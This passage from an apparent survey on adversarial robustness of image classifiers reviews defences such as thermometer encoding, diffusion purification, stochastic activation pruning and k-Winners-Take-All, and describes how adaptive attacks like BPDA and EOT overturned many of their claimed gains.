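The figures for adversarial training alone come from 1,000 images. Li and colleagues ran the BPDA attack themselves and got a higher success rate than Athalye and colleagues, so the score here is 21.2% rather than 30%.

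The comparison between the first and last columns reverses as the attacks get stronger. Adding the encoding seems to improve robust accuracy by 16 points under ZOO, makes almost no difference under QL, and lowers it by nearly 38 points under NATTACK. ZOO never succeeded against either encoded network, probably because it estimates slopes by changing a pixel very slightly, which seldom changes the code. An evaluator who relied on ZOO as a black-box check would have concluded that the encoding alone was a perfect defence.

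Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked the same network by training four ordinary networks to imitate its logits on noisy copies of the test images, then making adversarial examples on the imitations. They succeeded on all 100 images they tried, but they minimised the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which averaged 2.79. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 0.031 gives a length of only 1.72. Their typical example was therefore well outside the budget at which Buckman and colleagues made their claim, so the attack is weaker evidence against that claim than its success rate suggests.

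### Later attempts with discretised inputs

Some later work kept using the original defence and its original attack. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) added a triplet loss, which pulls the network's output for an adversarial example towards its output for the clean image and away from that for an image of another class. On a thermometer-encoded network trained with seven attack steps, the error rate fell from 20.9% to 13.4% under the attack listed as PGD/LS-PGA, which would mean a robust accuracy of 86.6%. Under a single gradient step, it fell from 20.0% to 15.1%. The comparison includes no BPDA result for these networks, although the paper cites Athalye and colleagues as having broken this type of defence. Since LS-PGA had overstated the accuracy of a similar network by 50 points, the reported improvement is weak evidence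 of any real gain.

If the weak inner attack was the only problem, a network trained on discretised inputs against a stronger attack should do better. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, come closest to testing this. They rounded each pixel value to the nearest of k evenly spaced levels and gave the network the rounded number itself rather than a row of bits. Starting from Mądry's adversarially trained network, they continued adversarial training on rounded images, apparently with BPDA as the inner attack, since that is their example when describing the method. For the final evaluation on CIFAR-10, they used 40 steps of BPDA at a budget of 8/255, or 40 steps of PGD for the network without rounding.

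| Levels per colour channel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.35% | 38.32% |
| 8 | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| 16 | 87.65% | 47.18% |
| 32 | 87.60% | 47.13% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 87.25% | 45.50% |

With eight or more levels, the large drop seen with thermometer encoding disappears, which fits the explanation that LS-PGA was too weak an attack to train against. However, the gain over the baseline is at most 1.7 points, and even that is doubtful. Adding the rounding to Mądry's network without further training gave almost the same scores, between 46.80% and 47.20%, so the extra training contributed almost nothing. The attack on the rounded networks also had to use approximate gradients, while the attack on the baseline used exact ones. This could have made the attack slightly less effective, which would be enough to explain a difference of this size.

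Chen and colleagues then tested whether levels chosen to suit the data would do better than evenly spaced ones. One of their methods adds the most common pixel colour in the training images to a codebook, discards all colours within a set distance of it, and repeats until the codebook is full. It then replaces each pixel with the nearest colour in the codebook. With 300 colours and further adversarial training, robust accuracy was 46.6%, and a standard clustering method reached 47.1%. Smaller codebooks did worse, with 43.8% for ten colours and 33.2% for two.

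On MNIST, by contrast, rounding the input of an adversarially trained network to two levels raised robust accuracy from 92.72% to 97.32% under 100 steps of BPDA at a budget of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 cannot push them across the threshold halfway between. Chen and colleagues proved for some MNIST images that no attack within the budget would succeed. The pixel values of colour photographs do not form such separate groups. Closely spaced levels preserve the picture but leave many pixels near a threshold. Spacing the levels widely enough to stop the attacker erases detail that the classifier needs, which is why the two-level network in the table classifies only 78.35% of clean images correctly.

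## Transforming or purifying the input before classification

Thermometer encoding changes the format of the input image, but a larger group of defences keeps the format and is designed to remove the perturbation, for example by compressing the image or passing it through a generative model that returns something closer to a natural photograph. These defences have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans the image x and f classifies the result. A designer can put g in front of any classifier, including an adversarially trained one.

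### Why a cleaned image is still easy to attack

The cleaning function g should map x + δ to nearly the same image as x for every permitted perturbation δ, so that the perturbation does not reach the classifier. This requirement conflicts with the need to preserve the content of ordinary images, without which clean accuracy drops. Most early designers gave priority to preserving content, which kept g(x) close to x.

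Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences with BPDA, which ignores the transformation g on the backward pass because g barely changes the image. If g is smooth, the attacker can differentiate through the whole defence without this approximation.

Closeness also means that much of the perturbation gets through. Suppose g blurs the image slightly. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next mostly averages out, but one that raises a whole patch by 8 passes through almost unchanged. An attack that runs the real g on every forward pass keeps only the changes that still raise the loss, so the attacker does not have to work out in advance which patterns survive.

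### Compression, cropping and random resizing

In 2018, Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations for ImageNet classifiers. Three are standard image operations: cropping and rescaling, using fewer bits per pixel value, and JPEG compression. The fourth drops random pixels and fills the gaps by total variance minimisation, which favours smooth images that agree with the remaining pixels. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The best transformation kept more than 60% accuracy in their own tests. They had not managed a white-box attack, which they attributed to the attacker not knowing the random draws.

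Athalye and colleagues needed only EOT against cropping and only BPDA against bit reduction and JPEG. Total variance minimisation and quilting are random and non-differentiable, so the attack on them combined EOT with BPDA. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest transformation, at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues considered.

Xie and colleagues, also in 2018, relied on randomness alone. Their defence rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330, then pads it with zeros at a random position to a width of 331, which gives about 12,500 possible patterns. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible, but EOT requires only a sample of them. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, even when they counted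 an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier on all ten random draws.

Guo and colleagues also tried their transformations with adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Athalye and colleagues attacked the transformations on a standard network, so their results refute the claim that a transformation is enough by itself but leave open what it might add to a robust network.

### PixelDefend

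The same attackers also tested PixelDefend combined with adversarial training. Song and colleagues proposed PixelDefend in 2018, using a PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to any image. They argued that adversarial examples are mainly images to which this model assigns low probability. PixelDefend searches within the perturbation budget around the input for the most probable image, choosing pixel values greedily, and gives that image to the classifier.

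Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend gave an ordinarily trained network 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They considered an attack on the full defence impractical because gradients vanish through the purifier's long chain of computations. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip that chain on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. When they put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

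An experiment on MNIST casts doubt on the premise that projecting inputs onto natural-looking images stops attacks. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator can produce images that are close to real digits but that the classifier gets wrong. Even a perfect purifier would return these images unchanged, so the attack would still succeed.

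### ME-Net

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, knew of these failures and designed their purifier to work with adversarial training from the start. ME-Net first destroys much of the image, and with it the fine structure of the perturbation, then reconstructs the picture from what is left:

1. Write the three colour channels side by side as one matrix with 32 rows and 96 columns.
2. Keep each of the 3,072 entries with probability p and set the others to zero. With p = 0.5, about 1,536 entries survive.
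3. Estimate the full matrix from the surviving entries and classify the result.

Matrix estimation relies on the fact that photographs contain a lot of repetition. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made from one column and one row, and its singular values measure the strength of these patterns. For the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five patterns account for 90% of the image's energy. One way to fill in the missing entries is to look for the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, among those that agree with the surviving entries:

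$$\min_{\hat M}\; \|\hat M\|_* \quad \text{such that } \hat M_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \text{ for every surviving entry } (i,j)$$

A faster method, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), computes the singular values of the masked matrix and discards the small ones.

For the combined defence, the inner attack was seven-step PGD with BPDA. Every step drew a new mask and reconstructed the image, and the backward pass ignored both operations. Yang and colleagues tested the trained ResNet-18 network with the same kind of attack, extended to 1,000 steps:

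| Attack steps (budget 8/255) | 7 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.2% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 45.0% |
| ME-Net, keeping 80–100% of entries | 57.4% | 51.5% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
| ME-Net, keeping 60–80% | 62.1% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| ME-Net, keeping 40–60% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 53.5% | 52.8% |

The gain of 7.8 points came from the same architecture, and the scores had almost stopped falling by 1,000 steps, but a levelled-off score only shows that this particular attack has stopped improving. The gain could also reflect noisier gradients, because the more entries ME-Net masks, the noisier the gradient and the more steps the attack needs to make progress. With the heaviest masking, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between 7 and 1,000 steps, compared with 2.2 points for adversarial training alone.

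Yang and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. The first searched for a perturbation on the reconstructed image, and the second restricted the perturbation to the image's main patterns. Accuracy was 62.5% under the first and 74.7% under the second, so both were weaker than plain BPDA. None of these attacks averaged the gradient over masks.

Tramèr and colleagues obtained the adversarially trained USVT version of ME-Net from its designers and reproduced an accuracy of about 50% under 200 steps of PGD with BPDA. When they averaged 40 gradients with different masks at each step, accuracy fell to 32%. The same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net had reduced the network's robust accuracy by at least eight points. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ME-Net to 26.3% on 1,000 images. Some of the last few points of that drop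 may be due to chance, because a bad mask can make the network misclassify an image even without an attack, but APGD with cross-entropy alone had already lowered accuracy to 30.1%.

The likely cause is a weak inner attack, as with thermometer encoding. Here the weakness came from taking each gradient from a single mask.

To find the source of the remaining robustness, Tramèr and colleagues then took an ME-Net classifier trained without adversarial examples, removed the masking and reconstruction, and attacked the bare network. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network drops to about zero, so training on masked images had made the weights slightly more robust. They also found that USVT barely reconstructs CIFAR-10 images, and that its output is roughly the masked image.

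This refutation has two limits. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the version adversarially trained with the nuclear norm, because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time, although the accuracy of an ordinarily trained version fell to 13%. They also tested only CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues had claimed their largest gain on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where they reported 69.4% for ME-Net and 47.1% for adversarial training alone. On MNIST they reported no gain, with 91.0% for ME-Net and 91.6% for adversarial training alone.

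### Mixup Inference

*Mixup Inference* (2019) describes a defence that blends the input with other images. For each input x it draws several images s from a fixed collection, forms the blends

$$\tilde{x} \;=\; \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,s$$

and averages the network's outputs over them. In the version tested on the adversarially trained network, the other images come from classes that the network did not predict for x. With λ = 0.6, a perturbation of 8 on the pixel scale shrinks to 4.8. The contrast of the original image shrinks by the same factor, however, so the perturbation is no weaker relative to the picture it alters. The designers' second argument was that a perturbation works only near the image for which the attacker made it, and that blending moves the input far away.

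The underlying network had gone through interpolated adversarial training, which also blends pairs of training images and their labels. The paper reports results for several other input transformations on the same network, including versions of those by Guo and Xie. All the accuracies below come from 200 steps of PGD against the network without the transformation:

| Transformation added | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an attack unaware of it |
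|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| Random rotation | 83.4% | 55.9% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | 82.1% | 57.9% |
| Cropping and resizing (Guo) | 83.9% | 60.3% |
| Mixup Inference | 84.2% | 63.3% |

Every transformation, even plain noise, appears to add between 11 and 21 points. An attacker who ignores the transformation tailors the perturbation to the exact pixels of one image, so almost any change to those pixels spoils it.

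The designers also ran an adaptive attack, which left accuracy at roughly 57%, suspiciously close to the result under the unaware attack. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it ran PGD several times, each time with an unreliable gradient, and then averaged the finished perturbations, which seldom produces a successful attack when the individual runs have failed. They instead averaged within each step of the attack, computing the gradient through the full set of blends and drawing new images every time. With fifty steps, their attack lowered accuracy to 43.9%.

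That is still 1.4 points above the network without Mixup Inference, but the original claim was a 21-point gain, and the defence lowers clean accuracy by more than five points. The attack on the combination ran for only 50 steps, and Tramèr and colleagues expected more steps or repetitions to reduce the remaining gain. The paper has no results from adaptive attacks on the other four transformations for this network, so there is no reason to trust their gains more.

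### Optimising the input at test time

Later purifiers run an optimisation on each test image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine such defences and always reported the accuracy of the underlying network as well. Five of the nine used a network that was already robust, which makes them combined defences in the sense that matters here:

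| Defence (budget 8/255, CIFAR-10) | Claimed | Found | Network alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purifier | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

None of the five defences improved on the network it was added to, so these results don't justify the extra computing time. Most did one or two points worse, a difference too small to establish real harm in tests on about 1,000 images.

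The anti-adversary defence could not have worked, because it does not change the network's decisions. It adjusts the image to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts, so an image that fooled the network before still fools it afterwards. The extra confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss, which stops PGD and also misleads black-box attacks that use the network's scores. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Accuracy was also the same in both cases, at 63.7%, on adversarial examples made with APGD against the undefended network.

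HD does almost the reverse, changing the image to raise the loss summed over all the classes, on the theory that wrong predictions are less stable and will change first. On three robust networks, HD appeared to gain 3 to 9 points against adversarial examples made without taking it into account. An attack with BPDA and EOT, which used a shortened version of HD to save time, reduced these gains to between −2.0 and +0.2 points.

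AID-purifier trains a second network to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones, then takes ten PGD steps on the input to make that network more likely to classify it as clean. Added to a classifier with PGD adversarial training, it reached 56.0% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the classifier alone, an apparent gain of nearly seven points over the classifier without it. When APGD attacked the purifier and classifier together, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the purifier, accuracy was 43.8%, which is 5.5 points lower than without the purifier. On CIFAR-100, the stronger attack turned an apparent gain of nine points into a loss of five.

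On SVHN, by contrast, AID-purifier raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% even under the direct attack. However, Croce and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% on SVHN, so the purifier had partly made up for the baseline network's poor training.

The contrastive purifier, by Mao and colleagues, adjusts the input until differently cropped or recoloured versions of it have similar internal features. Its original evaluation overstated its robustness because of how it reused AutoAttack. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the network already misclassifies the image, so making examples on a robust network and passing them to the full defence mostly tests clean images. The contrastive purifier's accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack's examples, but 63.9% on examples from a version of APGD that always returned its best attempt. The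 same mistake inflated the score of Stable Neural ODE by almost nine points.

The other four defences used networks with little or no robustness of their own. Three of them kept between 3.7% and 12.6% accuracy under attack, one at a budget of only 2/255. The fourth, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), kept 33.7%, down from a claimed 69.71%, although its network alone had 0%. ADP adds noise to the image and removes it with a learned model, as do the diffusion purifiers that soon replaced it.

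### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, researchers add noise to real images step by step and teach a network to undo the damage. At step t, with z a fresh draw of normal noise and β a small number that grows with t,

$$x_t \;=\; \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\; z$$

A purifier runs this process for a limited number of steps and then uses the model to remove the noise. It needs enough steps for the noise to swamp the perturbation, but few enough that the model doesn't generate a different picture. Under the usual schedule, 300 steps reduce the original image to 63% of its contrast and add noise with a variance of 0.606. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they increased the steps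 from 30 to 300, while robust accuracy rose only at first.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and claimed large improvements over both adversarial training and earlier purifiers. Its designers acknowledged it was too slow for real-time use. They attempted a strong white-box evaluation, which designers of earlier purifiers had mostly avoided.

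The gradient of a diffusion purifier g is difficult to obtain. The model redraws much of the image's detail, so g(x) is not close to x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers on clean inputs and finds that blurring and JPEG compression stay near the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. BPDA with the identity as its substitute therefore works against blurring and JPEG compression but does poorly against diffusion purifiers. Each denoising step is differentiable, so the exact gradient exists, but computing it directly means storing the intermediate results of every step, which often do not fit in memory.

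The DiffPure team saved memory by computing gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation. These gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead used a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, and backpropagated through those steps directly. Under PGD with EOT at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate's gradients.

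| Purifier | BPDA | Best attack with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP (another diffusion purifier) | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO (not based on diffusion) | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The ADP figure is close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had found with a different method. Lee and Kim also attacked Stable Neural ODE with direct gradients, which reduced its accuracy to 49.28%. That is more than four points below the 53.69% of its underlying network, and also lower than its accuracy on transferred examples. Against the diffusion purifiers, AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with EOT. It left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did.

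Later attacks have mostly improved the gradient or the loss. *DiffAttack* (2023) processes the denoising chain in segments to save memory and adds a loss at intermediate steps to make the reconstruction deviate before it reaches the classifier. *ADBM* (2024) reports that a new attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and 71.29% in the original evaluation.

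These figures show some real robustness, since an ordinary classifier without a purifier scores about zero. DiffPure does much less well as an alternative to adversarial training, which is how its proponents usually present it. Mądry's 2017 network scores 44.04% under AutoAttack without a purifier, and the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench scores 73.71%. The figures also don't measure what DiffPure would add to an adversarially trained network. Lee and Kim studied its settings with an ordinarily trained classifier, and a gain over zero does not carry over to a classifier that already resists most of the same perturbations.

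Results of evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still depend heavily on how much computing the attacker uses. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on a diffusion purifier produced no useful gradients and left accuracy at 69%. After 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 with gradients computed through the entire defence, the classifier still correctly labelled an average of 28.1% of the images it had labelled correctly without the attack, or about 20% of all images. That attack took two days on two large graphics processors.

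*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies diffusion purifiers to web pages that AI agents read, a different task with much larger images. Its attack differentiates exactly through every denoising step and recomputes intermediate results to save memory. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart with APGD lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15 points, although with only 20 pages the uncertainty ranged from 2.5 to 30 points. The same changes lowered a second purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points. Averaging over eight noise draws per step instead of two made little further difference to either purifier, so the length of the attack mattered more here than the averaging.

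New purifiers continue to appear. *NADD* (2026) tests one with EOT over 20 draws and warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness, which is an improvement on 2022 practice. Like many papers in this area, it measures robust accuracy on only 512 images because the attacks require so much computation. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error for that sample is about ±4 percentage points, as large as many of the gains reported for combined defences.

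## Random and sparse activations

Purifiers change the image before it reaches the classifier. Other defences instead delete some of the network's activations or add noise to them.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated robustness as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a network and the attacker chooses a perturbation. The best strategy in such a game is generally random, because an opponent can exploit a fixed choice. Their method, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), therefore keeps a different random subset of activations on every pass through the network. This argument supports randomising in general, but gives no reason to think that randomly pruning activations is a good way to do it.

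In a layer with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, SAP gives each activation a probability in proportion to its size:

$$p_j \;=\; \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

It then makes r draws with replacement. An activation survives if at least one draw picks it, and SAP sets all the others to zero. The probability of surviving is

$$q_j \;=\; 1-(1-p_j)^r$$

SAP divides each survivor by its q_j. The activation then comes out as h_j/q_j with probability q_j and as zero otherwise, so its average is still h_j. Here is a layer with four activations and four draws:

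| Activation | Chance of being picked in one draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 87% | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 76% | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 59% | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 34% | 2.91 |

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) is more likely to keep larger activations. Athalye and colleagues mistakenly state the reverse, that SAP drops neurons with probability proportional to their absolute value.

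The number of draws controls how much SAP disturbs the network. With 40 draws instead of four, even the smallest activation in the table would survive 98.5% of the time, and SAP would barely change the layer. Fewer draws add randomness but lower clean accuracy. Dhillon and colleagues mostly used SAP-100, which makes as many draws as the layer has activations. Because SAP tends to keep the large activations, they could add it to a trained network without retraining. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, SAP-100 lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%.

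### SAP with adversarial training

Dhillon and colleagues also added SAP-100 to an adversarially trained network, again without retraining. That network's adversarial training was much milder than Mądry's. Only 20% of its training images were adversarial, with a budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and they were generated by attacking the network from the previous epoch. The network labelled 75.0% of clean images correctly and kept 67.5% accuracy at a budget of 4.

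Adding SAP lowered clean accuracy to 74.1% and made little difference at small budgets. At budgets of 16 and 32, both well above the usual 8, it raised accuracy by 7.8 and 7.9 points, and Dhillon and colleagues concluded that the benefits of SAP and adversarial training add up. The attack took a single signed gradient step, although it averaged the gradient over 100 random draws.

The same paper also tested a longer attack on the ordinarily trained network, using steps of 1 and averaging ten gradients at each step. At a budget of 4, SAP-100 kept 76.7% accuracy under this attack, but only 50.8% on adversarial examples made on the network without SAP. An attacker who ignored the defence therefore did 26 points better than one who took it into account, which was already a warning sign. Dhillon and colleagues explained that iterative attacks on SAP are noisier and need far more computation. A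 single backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors.

Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten gradients per step, so the amount of averaging cannot explain why their attack did so much better. They changed two things. They ran their attacks for at least 100 steps, whereas a step size of 1 and a budget of 4 allow only four. They also fixed a numerical fault, in which dividing by numbers very close to zero made the gradients explode. The survival probability q_j is that small whenever an activation is tiny compared with the rest of its layer.

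Their attack reduced the accuracy of SAP alone to 9% at a budget of 0.015 (about 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale) and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten passes.

Athalye and colleagues report no separate attack on the adversarially trained version. The evidence for its gain of nearly eight points still comes from the designers' one-step attack, and the gain is measured against a baseline that did not use PGD adversarial training.

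### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao and colleagues proposed a defence in 2020 that uses no randomness. Their k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) rule replaces the usual activation function of a layer and keeps only the k largest values:

$$\phi_k(y)_j \;=\; \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designers set k to a fixed share of each layer's size and reported their best results with a share of 10%.

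With k = 2, a layer with the values 4, 3, 2.99 and 1 passes on 4, 3, 0 and 0. If a perturbation raises the third value by 0.02, it overtakes the second, and the layer passes on 4, 0, 3.01 and 0, so two of the outputs change by about 3. The next layer then keeps its own two largest values, computed from inputs that have jumped, so the jumps can multiply through the network.

Most defences that mask gradients do so by accident, but k-WTA's designers intended it. Tramèr and colleagues examined k-WTA for that reason, since its success would have contradicted the common view that masking gradients is a fundamental flaw. They plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class as they moved away from a clean image in a random direction. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the gap repeatedly jumped to a new level and stayed roughly constant until the next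 jump. A gradient computed between jumps is correct, but it carries no information about the next jump.

The original tests used PGD with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. The designers also tested adversarial examples generated on an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. The claimed accuracy for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 50.0%, and Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred examples can rarely refute a claim below about 50% because they typically succeed less than half the time.

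Their own attack smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average gradient over a whole neighbourhood of the image. At each of 100 steps, it used M = 20,000 noisy copies, made by adding and subtracting random perturbations δ with a standard deviation σ of 8/255. One standard way to make such an estimate uses only the loss L at the noisy copies:

$$g(x) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\,\left[\,L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\,\right]$$

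If adding δ gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the estimate moves towards δ. Each comparison spans many plateaus, so the sum reflects the overall trend of the loss. The formula printed by Tramèr and colleagues instead averages the network's own gradients at the noisy copies. This is probably a slip, because they describe the idea behind the attack as a black-box estimate from finite differences, and their formula divides by σ, which a plain average of gradients would not need. Averaging the slopes of the plateaus would also miss the jumps between them.

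The attack reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 0%, compared with the 13.1% its designers had claimed, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.16%. A ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%, so k-WTA removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training provides. The likely cause is again a weak inner attack, because PGD makes little progress on a jagged loss. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the jumps can also directly create adversarial examples near images that the original network would classify confidently and correctly.

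The sparse network that Croce and Hein reduced to 18.50% with AutoAttack was also an adversarially trained k-WTA network, with a claimed accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack refuted that claim but left over 18 points more apparent robustness than the smoothing attack did. The claimed accuracies differ, which suggests that the two teams did not attack exactly the same network. That could explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in how the attacks work.

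Three of AutoAttack's four parts follow gradients that are valid only on the current plateau. The fourth, Square Attack, can cross plateaus because it compares the network's outputs before and after a sizeable change to the image, and it accounted for nearly all of the successful attacks. But it evaluates each change at a single point, where one jump in the output can hide the underlying trend, and it stops after 5,000 queries. The smoothing attack evaluates two million noisy copies of each image.

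### Noise injected during training

Dhillon and colleagues had also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of their trained network, which gave no robustness. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a small amount of noise (standard deviation 0.02), added only at test time, reduced one network to random guessing. Training with the noise restored clean accuracy. Raising the standard deviation to 0.07 then improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

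Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, introduced the defence that showed none of the five signs of masked gradients. It replaces a weight or activation v with

$$\tilde{v} \;=\; v + \alpha\,\eta$$

where η is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's own values, and the coefficient α is the learned strength of the noise. In the default version, all the weights in a layer share one coefficient. Rakin and colleagues reported that the method improved robustness against PGD and several other attacks, including black-box ones.

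Popovic and colleagues found the opposite on ResNet-50 at 4/255 once they averaged gradients over the noise. The table gives the default version's results in their other settings. For DeiT-S, a transformer, they added noise to only one set of weights in each block.

| Network and budget | Noise | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | No | 82.90% | 65.44% | – |
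| | Yes | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | No | 71.61% | 42.33% | – |
| | Yes | 73.50% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | No | 65.04% | 27.24% | – |
| | Yes | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

The sparser noise in the transformer produced a smaller apparent gain and a smaller real loss. The attack on the transformer averaged only five gradients per step, compared with 25 for ResNet-50, so a more thorough attack might show a larger loss.

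Clean accuracy rose in all 16 combinations that Popovic and colleagues tried, even as robust accuracy fell. Training on weaker adversarial examples typically has both effects. The noise probably disrupted the inner attack, leaving the networks closer to ordinarily trained ones. These experiments took their inner attack from a fast training recipe, so full PGD training with EOT in the inner attack might give a different result.

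The same experiments cast doubt on SAP's gain with adversarial training. In seven of the 16 combinations, the noisy network still looked better than its baseline under a single averaged gradient step. A ResNet-50 version with a separate noise coefficient for each weight kept 62.86% accuracy at 4/255 under such a step, compared with 61.72% without noise. After ten averaged steps, its accuracy was 48.00%, compared with 50.94% without noise. Averaging the gradient is therefore not enough if the attack takes only one step, and the published gain for adversarially trained SAP was measured with this kind of attack.

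### The Feynman-Kac ResNet ensemble

One noise-injecting defence lost much less accuracy under stronger attacks. In 2019, Wang and colleagues proposed adding Gaussian noise inside each residual block of a ResNet, adversarially training several such networks together, and averaging their outputs. The defence takes its name from the Feynman-Kac formula, which expresses the solution of certain differential equations as an average over random paths.

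The designers reported a robust accuracy of 51.48% for an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein ran the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks and measured 45.56%. The two versions of APGD left accuracies of 48.81% and 49.37% when run separately. Square Attack left 78.61%, less than four points below the clean accuracy of 82.39%.

The ensemble's 45.56% is 1.5 points above the 44.04% of Mądry's released network under AutoAttack. This does not show the noise helps, because the two networks have different architectures and the ensemble averages five models. The proper baseline would be five networks of the same size, trained adversarially without noise and averaged in the same way.

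### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, published in 2024, is deterministic and needs no retraining. It goes into a network that has already had adversarial training, next to the activation functions. For each channel of features, it uses the mean μ and a threshold T in proportion to the channel's usual spread, and replaces a feature a with

$$\mathrm{MS}(a) \;=\; \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le T \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

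If the mean is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, a feature of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while a feature of 2.5 stays the same. The designers argued that small deviations from the mean contribute little to correct classification but let an attacker build up a perturbation. They first reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.07% to 72.08% on CIFAR-10, using the best network on RobustBench at the time, and from 59.56% to 59.64% on ImageNet, a gain that is negligible even if accurate.

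MeanSparse has zero gradient inside the band around the mean, as the thermometer code does between its thresholds, so the attacker needs BPDA. The identity function should work well as the substitute because MeanSparse changes the network's behaviour very little. Adding MeanSparse lowered clean accuracy from 93.68% to 93.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.22% to 75.13% on CIFAR-100.

On RobustBench, the apparent gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared under BPDA, as described earlier, and the same happened on CIFAR-100:

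| Dataset (budget 8/255) | Network alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
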